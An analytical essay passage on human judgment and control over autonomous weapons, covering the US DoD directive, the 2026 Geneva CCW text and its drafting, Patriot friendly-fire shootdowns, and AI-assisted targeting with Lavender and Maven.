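The American wording is older than Article 36's phrase. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), signed that November, required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So officials didn't choose "judgment" as an answer to "control", although they later defended it as one. The department kept the clause in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its revision of the directive.

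Zamani quotes the United States as arguing that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". In the US view, no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person. The objection has some merit. An artillery officer who chooses to shell a village is exercising very poor judgment despite having control of the weapon. A commander can also exercise judgment before launching a missile that nobody can recall, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still change its course.

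The clause is loose. It requires weapons to be "designed to allow" judgment, which is a requirement for engineers and doesn't by itself oblige anyone to exercise that judgment. It covers both commanders and operators, so the relevant decision may come long before the strike. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and "the use of force" is broader than a single attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, corrects a general and a news outlet who believed that the Pentagon required a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear in its policy.

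Other paragraphs are more demanding. A system must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. Roff argued in a December 2016 paper that "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" come to essentially the same thing, and the details largely bear her out:

| | Roff and Moyes | Department of Defense, 2023 text |
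|---|---|---|
| Technology | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Realistic tests against an enemy that adapts; auditable technology |
| Information | Outcome sought, technology and context | A display that trained operators understand, with feedback on the system's status |
| Intervention | Possible in time, by a person, a process or another system | Clear procedures to switch functions on and off |
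| Accountability | Identifiable people who face consequences | Personnel remain responsible and must follow the law of war |
| Unit of human judgment | Each attack | The use of force |

The last row is the exception, and it matters for the munition over the hospital. Roff and Moyes would ask whether the strike at five o'clock was part of the attack that the commander judged at noon. Under the directive, the commander could answer that the munition struck within the intended district and nine hours. The law of war, including the duty to take precautions, would still apply, but the directive's clause on judgment would add little to it.

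### Three signatures, twice

The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through its review procedure. Before formal development begins, a weapon must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon goes into service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can send an approved weapon back through both stages.

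Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by shooting at objects rather than people
- supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic jamming

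These exemptions are fairly narrow and resemble the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow. The nine-hour munition falls under none of them, so it would need all the signatures, which it could still get. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

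The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous language of 2012 when it could have clarified it. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that a weapon that fails an American review today might pass after a change of policy.

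### The order to rewrite the directive

That change may already have come. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether a new version had replaced the 2023 text by December.

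Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about what a quick rewrite of the directive would remove, and in a June letter he asked the defence secretary how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A Senate defence bill would write the vaguest part of the directive, human judgment, into law, along with some of its testing rules and a duty to report incidents to Congress. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

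The department was meanwhile in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over who may set limits on military AI. It wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the department's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercive actions against the company. NSPM-11 later required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. On weapons, Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, which allows a fully autonomous weapon that passes review. The government can fairly argue that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide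 how the armed forces fight. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomy because the department can rewrite the main American rule on human judgment by itself.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Zamani mainly criticizes meaningful human control for not having become a clear and enforceable standard. He cites the elements that governments put forward for a 2024 UN report, which include the ability to change a weapon's mission and to interrupt or deactivate it. A munition that picks its own target after launch and can't be recalled allows neither. Yet a person decided to launch it, so it is fairly easy to establish who is accountable. Zamani also asks whether the phrase would prohibit software that plans operations in place of staff officers or merely require an off switch. He concludes that the phrase works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test for soldiers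 in battle.

Holland Michel (2026) argues in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that "meaningful" control is too passive. An operator can have a kill switch and a responsible chain of command and never think about either. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases. A weapon's interface could help by making the user check other sources for civilians before approving an attack. That requirement is useful, and an inspector could test for it. Mindfulness itself is harder to verify, since the drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it would have seemed mindful on camera. Holland Michel also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which is a problem for a ship's crew with a few seconds to stop a missile.

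Roff thinks much of the criticism attacks something she and Moyes never proposed. In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she argues that meaningful human control means processes and rules people create, not physical control of the weapon. Nobody has ever had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether a slingstone or a nuclear missile. She adds that insisting on a finger on the trigger can lead armies to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon, and so to kill more people.

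This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control requires operating a weapon by hand. It only partly answers Zamani, who also concludes in favour of rules on design and review over a battlefield test. Processes and rules are enforceable if they are specific. After the strike on the hospital, an investigator could establish whether the commander had read the latest intelligence, knew what the munition's sensor could detect, and had set a time limit. But neither the four elements nor the directive gives a figure, so the investigator could not determine whether nine hours was too long.

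## The text on autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva in 2026

The Geneva text lists the kinds of limit that people using an autonomous weapon should set, but it doesn't set a maximum number of hours. The 128 countries that accepted the list include several that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. How much a person has to do to follow the text depends on a few words that delegations were still changing in the final week.

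### A forum that needs everyone's consent

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works through protocols, each a short treaty on one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary bombs. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like this precedent because governments agreed to the ban before armies came to rely on such lasers.

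The consensus rule makes weak texts likely, but it also keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, since nobody can outvote them. Governments that lost patience with the convention negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside it, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts. The meetings became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017 (US Congressional Research Service, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He told a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal session over those three years, working from a draft that he kept revising (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

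On the last afternoon, Friday 4 September, the group had still not agreed on a report. The chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called delegates back at 7:30 that evening. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, but officially the group adopted its report on Friday.

### What happened to the word "human"

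In 2019 the group had adopted eleven guiding principles. They kept humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons but didn't require human control of the weapon. They called for "human-machine interaction", whose quality and extent would depend on factors such as the operational context. That commits a government to very little, since a technician who loads a map into a drone is interacting with it.

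The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went much further. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. "Judgement" was the Pentagon's preferred term, and "control" was the one Article 36 had campaigned for. Campaigners wanted "meaningful" instead of "context-appropriate", which allows less control over a weapon used in an empty sea than over one used in a town. The phrase leaves open who decides what the context requires, and in practice the attacker will. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists on its website a side event on 1 September 2026 whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

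The control clause in the July 2026 draft was paragraph 36, which had four measures under it. The chair then suggested revisions, and campaigners evidently worried about how these would affect the word "human". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty strongly recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

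Two days later, the chair circulated another draft. He explained in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had deleted the old paragraph 34, so the control clause became paragraph 35. He sent paragraphs 34 to 37 to an informal meeting that evening as a single package.

The adopted version seems to refer to "control and human judgment", so that "human" qualifies "judgment" but no longer clearly qualifies "control". Hours before adoption, Türkiye's representative spoke of references to that phrase throughout the text, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair used the same word order when he presented the adopted report the following week. Speech-recognition software produced both transcripts and once garbled the phrase as "controlling human judgment", but it probably didn't drop "human" before "control"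 from both speakers' remarks.

| Text | The human role |
|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Human responsibility, and "human-machine interaction" |
| Draft of December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Draft of July 2026 | Human judgment and control, with four measures in paragraph 36 |
| Report of 4 September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", in the chair's and Türkiye's words |

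Engineers would readily accept that control doesn't require a human. Software that keeps a drone inside a set area, for example, controls the drone. A government could argue that such software provides the control, and that the commander only has to exercise judgment before launch. The September draft kept provisions on human responsibility, as Armenia noted with approval, so someone would still have to answer for what the software did, though that person might be in control only in name.

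Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It didn't name the delegations or the changes. The new order is closer to the wording of the US directive, which mentions judgment but not control, but that doesn't show that the United States asked for it.

### Which measures need a person during the attack

A general demand for control and judgment gives an officer little guidance, so the measures that specify what it requires matter more. The December draft had five. The July draft dropped one, which would have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". In September the chair split one of the remaining four in two, which is presumably why Türkiye cited the rule on mission parameters as 36(d), although it was third in the July draft.

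The table below shows the minimum a person would have to do under each measure. It follows the December wording, which later drafts adjusted.

| Measure | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Nothing, unless new facts call for a new assessment |
| Anticipated effects | Those responsible work out what the weapon is likely to do | Nothing |
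| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Someone sets the limits | Nothing, if the weapon keeps to them by itself |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Someone sets the parameters | A human has to intervene only if the parameters change significantly |
| Deactivation | Engineers fit a remote off switch or a self-destruct mechanism | Nothing, if the weapon can destroy or disable itself |

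A munition with no radio link could therefore satisfy every measure. Its commander would study the area, set the limits, launch it and play no further part. If it found no target within its one-hour limit, it would destroy itself.

The Geneva text mostly defines control as operating limits set in advance. This isn't necessarily a defect, since well-chosen limits can give a commander more say than hurried approvals give an officer. But the definition then depends on how well people can predict what will happen inside those limits.

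Suppose that in the district searched by the munition that struck a radar beside a hospital, an enemy crew parks a radar next to a protected building at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance that this happens at least once during a flight of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 59% for nine hours, about 10% for one hour and about 3% for 20 minutes. Halving the search area would roughly halve the rate. Limiting the number of engagements instead caps the number of mistaken strikes, so a munition limited to one engagement may still hit the wrong radar but can't hit three more.

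The figures are invented, and a real commander would rarely have a reliable rate to put into the formula. The enemy may also park radars beside hospitals on purpose once it learns how the munition works. One of the text's prohibitions, the closest it comes to a time limit, could help here. The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires, and the July draft kept the rule as paragraph 32. Under that rule, a commander who doesn't know how often radars are placed beside hospitals would struggle to defend a nine-hour flight, but could much more easily defend a 20-minute flight over fields that a scout had just checked.

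The measure on mission parameters is meant to stop a weapon from changing its own orders, including through machine learning during the mission. In December it covered changes made "significantly". The chair later preferred "material", which he thought less ambiguous than words like "substantially", but the terms seem to differ little. A drone that detours 50 metres around a storm has surely not made a material change, and one that adds lorries to its list of targets surely has, but one that extends a one-hour search by ten minutes might or might not have.

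Türkiye stated for the record that it understands 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could be a much wider permission, because a drone allowed to defend itself could fire at people its commander never considered, in a place where the commander didn't expect a fight. On Türkiye's reading, nobody would need to approve the shot, because no mission parameter has changed.

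The deactivation measure in the December draft could be met by a timer, without a person involved. It said states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A timer is useful against a weapon that has been lost or has found no target, but it won't stop a strike on a bus that has just filled with civilians.

The September revisions also weakened a requirement that the weapons be understood. The December draft asked states to ensure that the capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects of these weapons "are understood", through realistic testing and through training for commanders and operators. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording would ask states to ensure only that these "can be understood". He has a point, since no government can guarantee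 what a commander or operator has understood. But a state could meet the new wording by issuing a manual that nobody reads. The American clause on human judgment has the same weakness.

The measures were also recommendations in the December draft, under which states "should" ensure control by these means "inter alia" (among others). The prohibitions were firmer but mostly restated existing law.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

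None of this applies unless a weapon falls within paragraph 25, which the Geneva group calls a characterisation, since some governments didn't want to commit themselves to a definition. Aurel Sari quotes the adopted wording in his essay for EJIL: Talk!, and it has four parts:

- "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system can be a network and doesn't have to be a single machine.
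- "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The test is what the system can do, whatever its users intend.
- "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair explained that, read with subparagraph (b), this still covers a system with that capability when it is used only to destroy equipment.
- "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A commander who set the target profile the day before doesn't count as intervening.

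The text also covers a weapon whose attacks an officer can veto, because the weapon can attack if the officer does nothing. It covers a ship's gun with an automatic mode too, even while the crew fires it by hand. A government therefore can't exempt a weapon from the text merely by promising that someone will supervise it.

By contrast, a system that proposes targets and physically can't fire until a human approves falls outside paragraph 25, even if the human approves a proposal every 20 seconds without looking at it. The law of armed conflict still applies to such a system, but the Geneva measures don't. If approval is only a setting that a technician can switch off, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the system is capable of attacking without approval and therefore falls within paragraph 25.

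An earlier wording, provisionally agreed in November 2024 and quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. Since December 2025, the drafts have required a system to identify, select and engage a target. If a person points a munition at a column of vehicles and the munition picks one to hit, it selects and engages a target but arguably doesn't identify it.

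### The understandings the chair put on record

The treatment of that column worried delegations too. Before the group adopted the text without a vote, the chair read out several understandings on paragraph 25. He said that the whole paragraph is based on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. He also said that "specific group of targets", which the paragraph treats differently from general target profiles, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves selected, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon.

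So targeting "those 12 tanks on the river road" and targeting "any tank in this valley" can lead to different legal results, even if the same munition flies the same route. The distinction makes sense at launch, when the commander has seen the 12 tanks and judged them, but less sense three hours later, when the formation has scattered and refugees are using the road. The chair's explanation doesn't cover how long a group continues to count as specific.

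These understandings are in the meeting's record but not in the text. A future negotiator can cite them as evidence of what the group meant, but a government that dislikes them can reply that it agreed only to the text.

Sari has a different worry about the phrase "operating together", which is looser than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts. He takes the earlier phrase to mean components that the weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under that wording. The chair told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers normally integrate components on purpose, whereas a sensor can contribute to a strike without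 anyone having designed it for that weapon.

Sari adds that "capable of" makes the problem bigger. A radar or a data-processing program might count as part of a weapon system just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States that belong to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must review new weapons for legality, and might then have to review the radar too. Sari doesn't think a wide scope is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether anyone intended this result.

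The understandings of 4 September don't resolve his objection, since they deal with capability and groups of targets, not with "operating together". A broad reading has one clear advantage for human control. If the sensor that chooses the target is outside the legal boundary of the weapon, an inspector might examine only the missile, which flies where the network sends it. But a boundary that changes with each engagement is difficult to inspect.

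### What Türkiye, Russia and the United States would accept

Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that remove much of the text's force. In its view, the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It read every "must" in the text as reflecting only obligations that a state already has, and noted that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

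Türkiye is right that the measures don't require constant control, as the table of measures shows. Its claim that the text adds no new standard is harder to assess, because the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to take precautions but contains no general list of limits on duration, area and number of engagements. If the measures become binding, they will at least make it easier to identify what a careless commander failed to do.

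Russia accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but it wanted states to decide on "specific forms and methods". Russia could then count a time limit as control, and another country could count a veto, without either breaking a common rule. Russia also told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. A more accurate weapon could kill fewer bystanders, which is a reason to allow accurate weapons but not a reason to let each government define control for itself.

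The United States also opposes a new treaty and has argued that existing law is enough. The word order in the adopted report fits the long-standing US preference for "judgment", and the emphasis on limits set before an attack fits the US view that no single form of human involvement suits every weapon. The United States still opposed turning the report into a mandate for a binding agreement.

### The missing paragraphs

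Under paragraph 34 of the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might dilute obligations that states already had. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

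Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations", but it still wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for a treaty. Switzerland had called the 3 September draft a minimum and warned that further dilution could cause the whole package to fail. France was less concerned and pointed out that the text was not a treaty and could be refined later. Supporters of a treaty accepted the report's weak wording because they expected to strengthen it, and opponents accepted some fairly specific wording because it didn't bind them.

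The ICRC and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the details in the July draft, especially the measures under paragraph 36. They also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which no draft contained. The ICRC's proposed clause would cover weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or that have a target profile representing people. The first part echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The clause would still allow a weapon to attack a crewed tank, because the target profile would describe the tank.

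The ICRC argues that a weapon that targets people would put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. A soldier can become protected within a second by dropping a rifle and raising both hands, and the weapon's sensors would have to recognise this as surrender. Limits on time and area don't help much with a change that fast. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would obtain such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows force in policing only as a last resort.

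The line between people and objects is imperfect, because tank crews surrender too, but people seldom mistake a tank for a civilian car, whereas a farmer with a shovel can look a lot like a soldier with a rifle. The ban would also be easier to verify than a requirement for context-appropriate judgment, because an inspector can examine a weapon's target profile. The clause seems the most useful of the proposed additions, though it would be among the hardest to get past governments that want drones to attack infantry.

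The group didn't include it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report didn't reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross has continued to press the point, most recently in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026).

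### Two years to draft something

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The experts had recommended that the parties consider and endorse the elements there and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The argument in November was mainly over whether the next stage should aim at a treaty.

In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

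Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. His proposal still included a "draft protocol", and protocols to this convention are treaties.

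The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without that promise. It gave governments two years to "elaborate" an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate to begin drafting a significant step forward. The article also includes Swissinfo's report that the United States was among those opposing a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and that campaigners saw the result as the lowest common denominator.

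Both accounts are fair. The word "elaborate" commits governments to drafting, and the previous mandate, which referred to "elements of an instrument", did not quite do that. But a political declaration would also fulfil the new mandate, and a treaty would still need the consent of the countries that refused in November to promise one.

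## Human approval in practice: air defence and target recommendation systems

Armed forces already use two of the forms of control in these texts: a crew can veto a weapon that would otherwise fire, or an officer must approve each target that software proposes. Public evidence on the veto is unusually good because several inquiries examined why it failed twice within two weeks in 2003.

### What the Patriot crews saw

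Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado with two men on board was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's account. As the aircraft began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply.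 The crew fired a missile, which killed both airmen.

The crew had little with which to check the conclusion on the screen. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler identification code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. Most of the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.

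The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The British board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been right.

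The second shootdown, on 2 April, involved more people. A Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the official summary described the operators as "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

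People in three places could have objected, so on paper there was more human control than in the Tornado case. But agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree could have made different mistakes. Hawley writes that earlier tests had shown Patriot's software was prone to misclassifying what it tracked. The official summary didn't explain how the operators were misled, but if all three groups relied on the same kind of software, the second and third reports added very little evidence to the first.

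### Trained to trust the system

British and American investigators both found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their drills covered generic threats and did not teach them to recognise false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

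That training would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. At one in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and more than four in five warnings would have been wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show why a crew can't assume that a particular warning is probably right just because the classifier is good.

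Two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, but this figure covers only the warnings that ended in a launch. The British and Defense Science Board summaries don't record how many false alarms crews rejected, so nobody can calculate from them how often the veto worked.

No one was prosecuted over either incident. US Central Command found that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also decided against disciplinary action over the F/A-18, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated launch procedures. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the operator was prosecuted. Prosecuting no one seems fairer, at least for the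 Tornado, because the British board listed the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training among the causes.

Hawley traces the problem back further. Over 25 years, Patriot had gradually changed from a machine soldiers operated into one they supervised, but the Army still trained them as operators. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew without testing whether a crew could do it. The general who commissioned the study complained of an "absolute trust in automation".

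### More control for the operator, and other remedies

The Defense Science Board called for more operator oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, along with better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air defence systems. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an identification check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit to show a warning whenever the transponder failed. The Army changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. It also tested a new coordination centre at battalion level, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to decide when to fire.

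Progress was uneven. A unit trained until the summer of 2006 and then tested the new software and the coordination centre. Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire shootdowns far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators for everything the software required of them. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems.

Several of the remedies would have worked without better judgment from the crew. Narrower criteria for an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, and so might a loaded identification code, but somebody has to get both right beforehand. A crew that has a veto but only a single symbol to go on can do little except guess, so giving the operator more control is also valuable, but only if the operator has some information that the software lacks or has misread.

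The same kind of mistake still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

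### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Air defence crews have so little time that a veto may be the most control they can have. Intelligence officers who approve targets for a bombing campaign can often take longer, so their approval of each target should be a stronger form of control than a veto, though it is disputed whether this was true in Gaza.

Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an article for the Israeli magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Early in the war, he wrote, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on a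 target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm the target was male.

At that speed one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. The check would also miss most errors that matter. If the software confused a militant with a civilian man who had a similar name or phone history, the check would not catch the mistake. No one could assess the likely harm to others in that time either. The Conversation describes another +972 claim, that a system called Where's Daddy? alerted the military when marked men returned home, often to their families. If so, the number of people in the house mattered as much as the target's identity.

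The Israeli military denied the main points in a statement to the Guardian. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom its forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. It rejected outright the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In an earlier statement, quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, it acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

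These accounts conflict on what the software did and on whether officers had to look at the underlying intelligence. They don't quite conflict on the 20-second figure, because the IDF described what its rules require and didn't say how long a review took, whereas +972's source described what officers did. Both could be accurate if officers neglected the rules, or if their superiors accepted a glance as an independent examination.

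RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concedes that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to tools used more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An independent examination would be especially important with tools like that. The 20-second figure still rests on +972's source.

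### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The scale is better documented for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a Central Command fact sheet lists more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days took seconds. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

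A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war. If a proper check takes two hours, a thousand checks would need 250 people, each working an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all the targets in under six hours.

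One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what a United Nations mission found and what Bloomberg reported, and the two kinds of claim deserve different weight:

| Claim about the Minab strike | Basis |
|---|---|
| A US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children | Finding of a UN fact-finding mission |
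| There are reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime | The same mission's legal assessment, which is not a verdict |
| US military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target | Bloomberg, citing people involved in an internal review |
| Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same unnamed people |
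| Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand | Bloomberg's reporting |
| A human made the final decision | The belief of David Petraeus, a retired US general |

The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* had relayed a CNN report of delays in July.

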